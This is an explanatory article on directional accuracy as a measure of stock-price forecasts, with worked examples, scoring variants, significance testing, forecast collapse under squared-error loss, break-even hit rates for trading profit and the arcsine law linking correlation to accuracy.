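# Directional accuracy in stock-price forecasting and its reliability over short test periods

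## What directional accuracy measures

Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the direction of a price change right. If a model forecasts a stock's closing price on ten days and gets the direction right on six, its directional accuracy is 60%. The size of the move doesn't matter, so a forecast of a 0.1% rise is correct whether the stock gains 0.1% or 10%. Many people call this figure the hit rate. Researchers usually report it with a measure of error size. *MM-FinEval* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting models, reports it with mean absolute error and a correlation.

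Directional accuracy is also called mean directional accuracy, directional symmetry, the direction statistic or, in the software library behind macroforecast's *success_ratio*, the success ratio. Two papers can use the same name for different calculations, and the differences can be large enough to make a mediocre record look good.

### Returns, horizons and loss

A return is a price change as a fraction of the starting price, so a stock that goes from $100 to $105 has returned 5%. Many papers instead use the log return, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the end price to the starting price (4.9% here), because daily log returns add up to the log return over the whole period. Both kinds of return have the same sign as the price change. Scoring direction on log returns or on prices therefore gives the same answer, as *XGBoost Forecasting of NEPSE Index Log Returns with Walk Forward Validation*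 (2026) notes for forecasts of a stock index.

The horizon is how far ahead a forecast applies, usually measured in trading days (a year has about 250). *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used eight horizons, from one trading day to 126. The test period is the data that researchers keep out of model-building and use only for scoring. This separation matters because a flexible model can fit almost any data it was trained on. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the last training outcome dates from December 2023 and the first test forecast from May 2025.

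Loss is a general word for a measure of error size, where lower is better. The usual choices for price forecasts are mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE). Write $y_i$ for the actual price that forecast $i$ was aiming at, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast, and $n$ for the number of forecasts:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat{y}_i|$$

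Squaring makes MSE very sensitive to a few big errors. Its square root, RMSE, is back in the units of the price.

Directional accuracy needs one more ingredient, the price $p_i$ at the moment of the forecast:

$$\text{DA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_i-p_i)=\operatorname{sign}(y_i-p_i)\right]$$

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The bold 1 is an indicator that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The average of these ones and zeros is the share of forecasts whose predicted direction matches the actual direction.

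### Ten days, scored two ways

Suppose a stock closes at $100, and each evening for ten days a model forecasts the next day's close. The prices below are invented.

| Day | Actual price | Forecast | Actual change | Predicted change | Hit? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 101 | +2 | +1 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 101 | 103 | −1 | +1 | no | 4 |
| 3 | 103 | 102 | +2 | +1 | yes | 1 |
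| 4 | 103 | 104 | 0 | +1 | no | 1 |
| 5 | 106 | 107 | +3 | +4 | yes | 1 |
| 6 | 104 | 105 | −2 | −1 | yes | 1 |
| 7 | 105 | 104 | +1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 8 | 107 | 106 | +2 | +1 | yes | 1 |
| 9 | 104 | 108 | −3 | +1 | no | 16 |
| 10 | 105 | 106 | +1 | +2 | yes | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 28, so the MSE is 2.8 and the RMSE is about $1.67. The MAE is $1.40. Six of the ten forecasts have the correct direction, so directional accuracy is 60%.

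Day 9 accounts for 16 of the 28 points of squared error but only one of the four directional misses. Directional accuracy also does not depend on the units of price. If the same prices are quoted in cents, the MSE becomes 28,000, while directional accuracy stays at 60%. Directional accuracy is therefore easy to compare across stocks at different price levels, unlike raw MSE.

An MSE of 2.8 means little without a baseline. Repeating the previous day's price would have given an MSE of 3.7 here, so the model did better than that. Its directional accuracy was no better than that of always predicting a rise, which would also have scored 60% because the stock rose on six of the ten days.

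Some variants of the directional score also count the size of the moves. The "mean directional value" in *R/accuracy.R*, part of the R forecasting package fabletools, adds the size of the actual move for every hit and subtracts it for every miss; mlr3forecast's *mlr measures fcst.mdv* gives the same formula. On the ten days above, the hits add $12 and the misses subtract $5, for an average of $0.70 a day. The fabletools code cites *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (Blaskowitz and Herwartz, 2011), which argues that directional forecasts are a useful guide to economic value when the score accounts for the size of the moves as well as their signs.

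Unweighted directional accuracy ignores the size of price moves, so it can mislead badly about profit. *Directional Price Forecasting in the Continuous Intraday Market* (2025) gives an example with two correct calls on moves of €1 and €2 and a wrong call on a move of €10. Accuracy is two thirds, but a trader who followed the calls would lose €7.

Guo and colleagues multiplied the hit indicator by a measure of how well the predicted size matched the actual one. When a stock gains 5%, a forecast of +3% scores about 75 points out of 100, a forecast of +0.5% about 18, and a forecast of −1% zero. They report plain directional accuracy separately, which seems right to me because the combined score alone wouldn't show whether forecasts of direction or of size had improved.

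### Where the predicted change starts

The formula above measures the predicted change from the last actual price, as does the fabletools code for mean directional accuracy. The *MeanDirectionalAccuracy* function in yohou, a Python forecasting library, instead compares the change between successive actual prices with the change between successive forecasts. Directional symmetry also makes this second comparison.

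On the ten days above, switching to the forecast-to-forecast rule cuts the score from 60% to 33%. Day 1 drops out because there is no earlier forecast to compare with, and only days 5, 6 and 8 remain hits. Before day 3, the stock stood at $101. The model forecast $102 and the price rose to $103, so the model correctly predicted a rise. But its forecast for day 2 had been $103, so the rule treats the lower forecast for day 3 as "down" and counts it as a miss.

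For one-day-ahead forecasts, the forecast-to-forecast formula seems to be a mistake, because it compares two forecasts made on different evenings with different information. It makes more sense when a model forecasts a whole path at once. A model that predicts the next 24 hourly prices does not have the actual price at hour 5 when it forecasts hour 6, so it never predicts a change from that price. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) used the formula to test models of this kind on currencies, cryptocurrencies and stock indices, and reported a mean directional accuracy of 50.08%. That figure measures how often the predicted path moved in the right direction from one hour to the next. It does not measure how often the models correctly predicted whether the price would be higher or lower at the end of the 24 hours, which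 is probably what an investor would want to know.

A common alternative for longer horizons is to measure both the predicted and actual changes from the price on the day of the forecast. Guo and colleagues do this, so each forecast has one predicted sign at a given horizon. For one-day-ahead forecasts, this is the same as measuring from the last actual price.

### Zero moves and zero forecasts

Prices sometimes don't move, as on day 4 of the example, and models sometimes forecast no change, as on day 7. The strict formula counts both days as misses because 0 does not match +1.

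Xu and Zhao (2023), in *How does node centrality in a complex network affect prediction?*, compute a direction statistic by multiplying the actual change by the predicted change and counting a hit whenever the product is zero or more. *A new hybrid approach for crude oil price forecasting* (2020) uses the same rule. Under it, days 4 and 7 both become hits and the example scores 80%. A model that repeats the last price always predicts a change of zero, so the product is always zero and its directional accuracy is 100%. I doubt this affected Xu and Zhao's results much, since a random forest will rarely output exactly yesterday's price and the assets they forecast rarely close unchanged. The rule would matter a lot for coarse price data, or for a model that tends to predict round numbers.

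Guo and colleagues instead score every zero forecast as wrong. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) scores only cases in which the price moved by more than a millionth, and counts a forecast of "no change" as wrong in those cases. *Directional Metrics*, a manual page for the Python library ds_utils, describes a function that leaves out zero moves by default. Users can set it to count them as misses, or as hits only if the forecast was also for no change.

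| Rule applied to the ten forecasts | Score |
|---|---|
| From last actual price, signs must match | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Same, zero moves left out | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Same, zero moves and zero forecasts left out | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| From last actual price, any zero is a hit | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| From last forecast, signs must match | 3 of 9 (33%) |

The treatment of zero moves also changes the score expected from guessing. Flipping a coin each evening for "up" or "down" would score 45% on average over these ten days if the zero move counts as a miss, and 55% if it counts as a hit. Excluding zero moves brings the expected score back to 50%. *M3* (2026) excludes them for this reason, since it forecasts prices seconds to minutes ahead, where unchanged prices are presumably common. Excluding zero forecasts is riskier because it lets a model skip the hard days, so the number of remaining forecasts matters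 as much as the score.

### Which returns, and whose

A stock can rise and still be a poor pick if the rest of the market rose more. A researcher therefore has to choose between the raw return and the return relative to the market, which is the stock's return minus that of an index. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) scores directional accuracy on the raw price move, but its companion loss measure uses the return above or below the S&P 500. It converts the target prices in stock research reports into buy calls (target at least 10% above the current price), sell calls (at least 10% below) and hold calls, and excludes the hold calls from directional accuracy. If a stock with a buy call gains 4% while the index gains 6%, the call counts as a hit for directional accuracy, but the loss measure penalises it for the two-point shortfall.

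In the same paper, "hit rate" means the share of cases in which the stock reached the target price, which is much harder than moving in the right direction. The term is easily confused with directional accuracy. Three months after publication, reports from OpenAI's research agent had a hit rate of 33.3% and a directional accuracy of 63.3%.

Studies also differ in how they combine results from several stocks. Guo and colleagues pool their 396 test forecasts, which cover more than a hundred stocks in each of three periods and mix short and long horizons, so every forecast counts equally. Saidd computes a score for each asset and then averages the scores. The two methods can give different results when some stocks have more forecasts than others. Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 forecasts right on one stock and 45 of 90 on another. Its pooled accuracy is 53 of 100, or 53%, but the average of the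 two stocks' scores is 65%, because the ten forecasts on the first stock count as much as the ninety on the second.

Pooling also produces large forecast counts that can look more reassuring than they should, since stocks tend to rise and fall together.

### Luck, in the language of coins

Even with precise definitions, a directional accuracy of 60% over ten days could be luck. Statisticians use four terms to discuss this, and coin flips can explain them all.

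Suppose a friend claims that a coin favours heads, tosses it ten times and gets six heads. The null hypothesis is the default explanation that a test is meant to rule out, here that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis were true. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time, so the p-value is 0.38, which is very weak evidence that the coin favours heads. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, because it is calculated by assuming that the coin is fair.

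The standard error is how far the share of heads in a run of coin tosses typically falls from the coin's true rate by chance alone. It shrinks slowly as the number of tosses grows. For a fair coin, it is about 16 percentage points with ten tosses and 5 with a hundred.

Power is the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size when the bias is real. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, ten tosses will produce the nine heads needed for a p-value below 0.05 only about 2% of the time. A hundred tosses will produce the required 59 heads only about one time in four. So a result that isn't statistically significant in a short run is weak evidence that the coin is fair.

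A null hypothesis has to include the score expected without skill. That score is 50% for a coin, but it is often higher for stocks because they tend to rise over long periods. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, tested a forecasting model 128 trading days ahead and measured 62.6% directional accuracy. The always-up rule, which predicts a rise every time, scored 70.4% on the same data.

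Low statistical power was a problem there too. A separate set of tests at the same horizon used S&P 500 stocks that the model had not trained on. Only forecasts that either the model or the always-up rule got right, but not both, could show a difference between the two. The three test windows contained 5, 5 and 20 such forecasts, and Cheung did not claim statistical significance at that horizon.

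## Why it is reported alongside loss

The baseline for directional accuracy is the always-up rule, and the baseline for MSE is a forecast of no change. Many models fail to beat the no-change forecast on MSE even when their predictions contain real information about direction. A forecast can also have a very low MSE on returns without predicting a direction. Researchers therefore tend to report both measures.

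### The zero forecast

Over short horizons, stock returns average close to zero. Suppose a stock's daily returns average 0.04%, with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 1.5%. The best constant forecast is 0.04%, with a mean squared error of 2.25 in squared percentage points. Forecasting zero every day gives 2.2516, which is 0.07% worse. A model can do much better only by predicting which days will be unusually good or bad, and most of that variation is unpredictable.

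The problem is hard to see in price levels. If the same stock trades at about $100, a forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's has a typical error of $1.50. If the price varies over the test period with a standard deviation of $15, that forecast accounts for 99% of the variation in price. On a chart, its line sits almost on top of the actual price, a day late. But the forecast never predicts a rise or a fall, so nobody could trade on it.

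Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, explains why training on squared error leads to this forecast. For any forecast $f$ of a return $y$, given the information $I$ available at the time:

$$E[(y-f)^2 \mid I] = \operatorname{Var}(y \mid I) + (E[y \mid I]-f)^2$$

No forecast can change the first term, and the second term is zero when $f$ is the average outcome given the available information. A common assumption in finance is that the expected future price is today's price. The best squared-error forecast is then a flat line for prices and zero for returns. A bigger model with more data should get closer to that flat line, so under this assumption better architectures won't fix the problem.

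Flexible models can also do much worse than the flat forecast. Andreoletti considers a model that finds the most similar stretch of past prices and copies what happened next. Its error includes the noise in both the old outcome and the new one, so its expected squared error is at least twice that of the flat forecast. PatchTST is a forecasting model built on the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. In a test on euro–dollar exchange rates at 30-second intervals, it had 1.71 times the squared error of a model that multiplied the last price by a constant, and it was worse in more than nine in ten of the roughly 230 test sessions.

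Models can also differ greatly in loss while barely differing in directional accuracy. In Saidd's comparison of nine neural networks, 33 of the 36 pairs of models differed significantly in RMSE. On currencies, the worst model's RMSE was 33 times the best model's. Yet across all 54 combinations of model, asset class and horizon, directional accuracy ranged only from 49.6% to 50.9%. Hourly markets may be hard to predict, or MSE training may have flattened the forecasts, and Saidd notes that the benchmark can't separate these explanations. The directional scores are even harder to interpret because they were calculated with a forecast-to-forecast formula.

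### How flat a good forecast should be

A forecast with some skill shouldn't be exactly zero, and a short calculation gives its best size. Let $x$ be the forecast and $y$ the actual return, both measured from their averages. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, and $r$ is the forecast correlation, which is positive for a forecast with skill. Now multiply every forecast by a constant $s$:

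$$E[(sx-y)^2] = s^2\sigma_x^2 - 2sr\sigma_x\sigma_y + \sigma_y^2$$

This is a parabola in $s$ with its lowest point at $s^* = r\sigma_y/\sigma_x$. The rescaled forecast has a standard deviation of

$$s^*\sigma_x = r\sigma_y$$

The forecast that minimizes MSE therefore has a spread of $s^* = r\sigma_y$, the forecast correlation times the spread of returns. Substituting $s^*$ into the first equation gives an MSE of $\sigma_y^2(1-r^2)$.

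If forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with returns, and the returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the best-scaled forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.1% and look almost flat beside the returns. Their MSE is 0.25% lower than that of the zero forecast, a difference that disappears if a paper rounds its results to two significant figures.

Multiplying a forecast by a positive number changes its MSE but not its sign, so its directional accuracy stays the same. The table shows five scalings of a forecast whose correlation with returns is 0.05. Its directional accuracy is 51.6% at every scale, assuming that forecasts and returns follow bell curves. The next section derives this figure.

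| Spread of forecasts, relative to returns | MSE, relative to the zero forecast | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the zero forecast) | 1.0000 | no direction |
| 0.05 (the best scale) | 0.9975 | 51.6% |
| 0.10 | 1.0000 | 51.6% |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 51.6% |
| 1.00 | 1.90 | 51.6% |

Once the spread is more than twice the best value, the forecast has a higher MSE than a forecast of zero, even though its directional information is intact. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives an extreme teaching example in which a variable rises by 0.5 every period. A forecast of −0.5 has an MSE of 1 and is always wrong about direction, while a forecast of +100.5 has an MSE of 10,000 and is always right.

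Absolute error has the same problem, because the forecast that minimises it is the median outcome, which equals the mean when returns are symmetric.

### Forecast collapse on 1,000 stocks

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines "forecast collapse" as forecasts that are nearly flat and also rank stocks poorly. The data cover hourly returns for 1,000 US stocks from 2015 to early 2026, with a test period starting in late 2022. A small Transformer read the previous 96 hourly observations for one stock and forecast its next return.

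When trained on MSE, the model made forecasts with 2.7% of the spread of actual returns and a forecast correlation of 0.046. The correlation was calculated across stocks within each hour and then averaged over 1,455 trading hours, so it measures how well the model ranked stocks against each other. At that correlation, the identity above gives a best spread of roughly 4.6%, so the forecasts were flatter than they should have been. The comparison is approximate because the identity applies hour by hour and the published figures are averages.

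The researchers also trained the model to forecast changes in trading volume for the same stocks, which are much more predictable than returns. The spread of those forecasts was 39% of the actual spread, and their correlation with the actual changes was 0.53. This is good evidence that the return forecasts were flat mostly because returns are hard to predict, not because of a bug in the model.

Training directly on correlation raised the correlation for returns to 0.124, but the forecasts were 25 times too spread out and their MSE was nearly a thousand times higher. A loss combining both goals gave a correlation of 0.126, with forecasts 1.8 times too spread out and an MSE about three times higher. In all twelve other model designs tested, the combined loss gave a higher MSE and a higher correlation than training on MSE alone, and the average correlation rose from 0.062 to 0.123. For each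 of these designs, selecting the model with the lower MSE would have meant selecting the one with worse rankings.

Low predictability explains why the forecasts are small, but it doesn't fully explain why they rank stocks poorly. MSE scores each stock separately, so it doesn't depend on how one stock's forecast relates to another stock's return. Wan and colleagues construct a two-stock example in which the MSE stays at exactly 1.40 while the average correlation across stocks goes from 0.032 to 0.371.

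MSE is also misleading when researchers compare a model's forecasts across stocks. A stock's MSE is the model's avoidable error plus the unpredictable noise in that stock's returns. Noise varies a lot between stocks, so a low MSE may mostly reflect low noise.

The results come from one set of stocks, which Wan and colleagues selected partly by volatility and length of history, and they don't claim that it represents the whole market. They found a similar pattern on 97 public forecasting tasks. Two large pretrained models kept about three quarters of the target's spread where simple baselines could predict at least 30% of its variance, but both kept under 6% where the baselines could predict less than 5%.

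### Break-even directional accuracy

How accurate about direction must a forecast be before its loss beats that of the zero forecast? Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, answer this for a simple model. Returns $y$ follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A forecast is a fraction $\rho$ of the true return plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_N$:

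$$\hat{y} = \rho y + \sigma_N\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$, $\rho=0.1$ and $\sigma_N=0.5$, this forecast gets the direction right 56.3% of the time, which would be an excellent result on stocks. In the paper's simulation, however, its errors were larger than the zero forecast's, with an MSE of 1.079 against 1.007 and an MAE of 0.826 against 0.795.

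The forecast error is $(\rho-1)y+\sigma_N\xi$, so its variance is $(1-\rho)^2\sigma^2+\sigma_N^2$. With these numbers that is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, which is higher than the zero forecast's error variance of 1 because the noise adds more error than the signal removes. The simulated figures differ slightly because of sampling.

The forecast breaks even when the two variances are equal. Solving for the smallest sufficient signal gives

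$$\rho_{\min}=1-\sqrt{1-(\sigma_N/\sigma)^2}$$

and a break-even directional accuracy of

$$\text{DA}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\rho_{\min}\sigma}{\sigma_N}\right)=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\sigma_N}{\sigma}\right)$$

The second form simplifies the first. When the noise is 10% of the spread of returns, a forecast needs 51.6% accuracy to match the zero forecast. At 25% it needs 54.0%, at 50% it needs 58.3%, and at 80% it needs 64.8%. At 100% it needs 75%, and with more noise than that, no forecast of this form can match the zero forecast.

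The same curve applies to MSE, MAE and any other loss that depends only on the size of the error and increases with it. The errors in this model are always normally distributed around zero, so the forecast whose errors are less spread out has the lower expected loss under all of these measures.

The thresholds apply to the model's raw forecasts, and rescaling those forecasts can lower the MSE. The example forecast has a correlation of 0.196 with returns but a spread of 0.51. Multiplying every forecast by 0.385 reduces the spread to 0.196 and the expected MSE from 1.06 to 0.96. The rescaled forecast beats a forecast of zero by about 4%, while directional accuracy stays at 56.3%. MSE can therefore detect skill, but it also depends on the scale of the forecasts. In practice, researchers have to estimate the right multiplier from past data, which is hard when the correlation is small.

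### Profits and error measures

The economic case for scoring direction goes back to the question of why companies pay for professional forecasts. Leitch and Tanner note in *Economic Forecast Evaluation* (1991) that a naive model often has about the same RMSE or MAE as the professionals. They suggest that companies still pay because these error measures may have little to do with the profits a forecast can produce.

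According to Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, one study calculated the profits from trading on forecasts of Treasury bill rates. It found no significant correlation between profit and RMSE, and the correlation often had the wrong sign, with larger errors going with larger profits. Directional accuracy was significantly correlated with profit. Dorfman and McIntosh also list earlier studies of money supply and federal funds rate forecasts that found no relationship between profits and point errors.

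Part of the link between direction and profit comes from the way such tests work. A common trading rule buys when the forecast is for a rise and sells when it is for a fall. The rule uses only the sign of the forecast, so an error in its size can't affect profit. Leitch and Tanner's result is therefore stronger evidence about traders who follow such a rule than about investors who buy more when the forecast is larger.

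Moosa and Vaz (2015), in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, ran a similar comparison with three forecasting models on 45 currency pairs. Profit again correlated more strongly with directional accuracy than with the size of the error. They also argue that a correct directional call is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. One reason is the interest rate gap between the two currencies. A trader who correctly bets on a currency that rises 0.2% still loses if that gap costs 0.3% over the same period.

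Dorfman and McIntosh ran a more practical test on hog prices, using quarterly forecasts from a structural economic model, a time-series model and an expert panel. Each quarter they traded on whichever source had done best over the previous year. Picking the source with the lowest recent MSE earned an average of $341 a quarter over 64 quarters, while picking the one with the highest recent profit earned $669. Profits varied by about $2,000 from quarter to quarter, so each average has a standard error of around $260. Choosing by profit earned more, as expected, but the difference could easily be luck.

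### Right on most days, and still losing

Directional accuracy ignores trading costs and the size of moves. The table shows ten invented days for a trader who holds a position of fixed size, buying after an "up" forecast and betting on a fall after a "down" forecast.

| Day | Actual return | Forecast | Hit? | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4% | up | yes | +0.4% |
| 2 | +0.3% | up | yes | +0.3% |
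| 3 | −0.2% | down | yes | +0.2% |
| 4 | +0.5% | up | yes | +0.5% |
| 5 | −2.1% | up | no | −2.1% |
| 6 | +0.3% | up | yes | +0.3% |
| 7 | −0.4% | down | yes | +0.4% |
| 8 | +1.6% | down | no | −1.6% |
| 9 | +0.2% | up | yes | +0.2% |
| 10 | −0.3% | up | no | −0.3% |

Seven of the ten forecasts are hits, so directional accuracy is 70%. The hits earn 2.3% and the misses lose 4.0%, so the trader loses 1.7% before trading costs. The trader makes ten purchases or sales: one to open the position, two for each of the four reversals, and one to close it. At 0.05% each, these trades bring the total loss to 2.2%.

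Let $G$ be the average gain on a hit, $L$ the average loss on a miss and $c$ the average cost per forecast. A forecaster with a hit rate of $h$ earns $hG-(1-h)L-c$ on average, so the hit rate needed to break even on profit is

$$h^*=\frac{L+c}{G+L}$$

In the example, $h^*$ is 83%. If a hit gains 1%, a miss loses 1%, and each forecast costs 0.1% to trade, $h^*$ is 55%. For an hourly forecast with typical moves of 0.2% and the same trading cost, $h^*$ is 75%. This is a big problem for short-horizon forecasts because typical moves get smaller as the horizon shortens, while trading costs stay the same.

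Simulations by Dorfman and McIntosh show how much this depends on the market. They generated artificial forecasts for corn and soybean futures at chosen hit rates, simulated 5,000 trading years at each rate, and charged $50 for each complete purchase and sale. The table gives the value of a year of forecasts to a trader who hardly minds risk, using 1988 prices and one contract.

| Hit rate | Corn | Soybeans |
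|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | +$6,421 |
| 60% | +$2,503 | +$18,775 |

Coin-flip forecasts lose about $6,200 in both markets, almost all of it from trading costs. Random forecasts change direction on about half of the 250 trading days, and 125 switches at $50 each come to $6,250. Linear interpolation between the table's values puts break-even accuracy at about 57% for corn and 52.5% for soybeans. Soybeans need lower accuracy because their contracts had much larger price moves in dollars. Perfect forecasts would have been worth about $120,000 a year on soybeans and $37,000 on corn.

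Of two forecasts with the same loss, the one with the higher hit rate can earn less. Jordà and Taylor (2010), in *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*, imagine an asset that returns +2%, +1%, −1% or −2% with equal probability. Signal A predicts the 1% moves perfectly but is very noisy on the 2% moves, and signal B does the reverse. Both have an RMSE of 7.07. Signal A gets the direction right 79% of the time and earns an average of 0.66% per period. Signal B is right 77% of the time but earns 1.04%, because its mistakes fall on the small moves.

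In published trading tests, directional accuracy can differ from the share of profitable days. *WaVeFuse* (2026), a model for forecasting stock indices, had a directional accuracy of 70.5% on Germany's DAX index, but its trading strategy made money on only 46.6% of the days on which it held a position. The two percentages cover different days, since the strategy stayed out of the market when the model forecast a fall. An accuracy of 70% on next-day index moves is suspiciously high, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of forecasting skill.

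Trading costs are also a problem when judging models by loss. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) points out that a more responsive model can have a lower MSE and still produce worse trading results, because its forecasts lead to more trading.

### Scoring the decision, and weighting hits by size

Economists have a more general answer, scoring a forecast by the decisions it leads to. Clive Granger and Hashem Pesaran made this case in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, using a problem with two states and two actions. In the stock market version, the price goes up or down and the investor buys or stays out. If buying gains $G$ in a rise and loses $L$ in a fall, and trading costs $c$, the investor should buy only when the probability of a rise exceeds $(L+c)/(G+L)$. This is the break-even formula from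 above, applied to each decision separately. A 55% chance of a rise may justify buying one stock but not another, because $G$, $L$ and $c$ can differ between them.

Granger and Pesaran also connect this approach to the Kuipers score, which meteorologists use to judge weather forecasts. For stocks, it is the share of rises the forecaster called correctly minus the share of falls wrongly called as rises. In the ten-day example these are five out of six and two out of four, so the score is 33 percentage points. The always-up rule scores zero, so the Kuipers score fixes one weakness of plain directional accuracy. But it ignores the size of moves, so it is positive here even though the forecaster lost money.

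Blaskowitz and Herwartz also present their size-sensitive score as a complement to squared error. They show that it is more robust to outlying forecasts, because only the sign of the forecast enters the score. If the price falls, a forecast of +500% is penalized no more than a forecast of +1%.

The easiest version to read is a magnitude-weighted hit rate. Each forecast counts in proportion to the size of the actual return $y_i$:

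$$W=\frac{\sum_i |y_i|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{hit}_i]}{\sum_i |y_i|}$$

In the ten-day example, $W$ is 2.3/6.3, or 37%, compared with a plain hit rate of 70%. The average gain per day before costs is $(2W-1)$ times the average absolute return, so a trader with a fixed position size makes money before costs exactly when $W$ is above 50%. The mean directional value in forecasting software is this average gain in units of price or return. Anatolyev and Gerko built a significance test on this kind of trading return, which a later section covers.

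Some training losses also account for direction. *DPAL* (2026) adds a penalty when the forecast and the actual return have opposite signs, equal to the size of their product, so getting the direction of a large move wrong is penalised more. Pfeffer and colleagues' loss penalises overshooting in the right direction less than undershooting or predicting the wrong direction, and this asymmetry grows with the size of the move.

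The new loss was tested on bitcoin returns over 15-minute and one-hour horizons, with 2,000 test forecasts at each. Across all moves, directional accuracy was 51% to 53% for models trained with the new loss and 51% to 52% for models trained on squared or absolute error, a difference that chance could explain. On moves larger than one standard deviation, the squared-error models were right 49.9% and 48.5% of the time at the two horizons, respectively, compared with 50% to 56% for the new-loss models. The standard error on those larger moves is about two points, and the 56% is the best of seven settings at one horizon, so the evidence for a real improvement is suggestive at most.

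Weighting by the size of the move makes the score noisier. Days 5 and 8 account for 59% of the total weight in the ten-day example, so the weighted score varies by chance about as much as a plain hit rate would over five days. If returns follow a bell curve and the forecasts have no skill, a weighted score over 100 forecasts varies about as much as a plain hit rate over 64. Stock returns have more extreme moves than a bell curve, so the equivalent number is below 64. Over a short test period, a weighted hit rate can depend almost entirely on one or two days.

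Cheung's benchmark reports directional accuracy relative to the always-up rule, alongside four measures of price error and the returns from individual trades over non-overlapping periods.

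## How large an edge a real signal produces

The arcsine law connects the two figures paired in the previous section, a forecast correlation of 0.05 and a directional accuracy of 51.6%. It also works in reverse, so a reader can calculate from a published accuracy how strong the signal behind it must have been.

### The arcsine law

Assume that forecasts $x$ and returns $y$ both average zero and are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve, and that the return is a multiple of the forecast plus independent bell-curve noise. Divide each by its own standard deviation to get $u = x/\sigma_x$ and $v = y/\sigma_y$, which leaves all the signs unchanged. If the forecast correlation is $r$, then

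$$v = r\,u + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $u$. The first term is the part of the return that the forecast captures, and the second is everything else.

Now plot each day as a point with coordinates $(u, z)$. Because $u$ and $z$ are independent and have the same spread, the cloud of points is circular, and every direction from the centre is equally likely. Write $R$ for a point's distance from the centre and $\varphi$ for its angle, so $u = R\cos\varphi$ and $z = R\sin\varphi$. Also define $\theta = \arcsin r$, so that $r = \sin\theta$ and $\sqrt{1-r^2} = \cos\theta$. Substituting these gives

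$$v = R(\sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi) = R\sin(\varphi+\theta)$$

The forecast is "up" when $u$ is positive, which happens for angles between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. The return is positive for angles between $-\theta$ and $\pi-\theta$. Both are true between $-\theta$ and $\pi/2$, an arc of length $\pi/2+\theta$. Correctly forecast falls occupy the opposite arc, which has the same length. Hits therefore cover $\pi+2\theta$ out of a full circle of $2\pi$:

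$$\text{DA} = \frac{\pi+2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Under the arcsine law, a correlation of zero gives 50% directional accuracy and a perfect correlation gives 100%. The arctangent formula that Pfeffer and colleagues use is the same law written in terms of signal and noise, but their signal coefficient is a regression slope, not a correlation. In their example, the slope is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.196, so putting the slope into the arcsine law would give 53.2% instead of the correct 56.3%.

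R², the share of the variance in returns that a forecast explains, equals $r^2$ when the forecast is scaled to minimize mean squared error (MSE), where $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and returns. It is also the fraction by which the forecast reduces MSE compared with always forecasting zero.

| Forecast correlation | Directional accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.6% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 0.25% |
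| 0.10 | 53.2% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 56.4% | 4% |

For small correlations, each extra 0.01 adds about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Doubling the correlation doubles the edge over a coin flip but quadruples R², so a weak signal barely lowers MSE. At a correlation of 0.05, the forecaster gets about 16 more directions right per thousand than a coin would, which is hard to detect in a short test.

The 51.6% is an average over strong and weak forecasts. A forecast $u$ standard deviations from zero is right with probability $\Phi(r|u|/\sqrt{1-r^2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a correlation of $r = 0.05$, that is 50% for forecasts near zero, 52% at one standard deviation and 54% at two. The strongest tenth of forecasts would be right about 54% of the time. A researcher can honestly report a higher number by scoring only the most confident forecasts, as long as the paper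 gives the share left out.

### Fat tails

Extreme daily returns are more common than under a bell curve, but the law can still hold. If each day's volatility multiplies that day's forecast and return by the same factor, their signs don't change and the law holds exactly.

The law slightly underestimates accuracy when volatility changes the size of returns but not the size of forecasts. Suppose returns are three times as volatile on one day in ten, and the forecast is equally good at direction on all days but no larger on the volatile ones. The large moves lower the correlation without changing directional accuracy, so a measured correlation of 0.05 goes with an accuracy of 51.8%.

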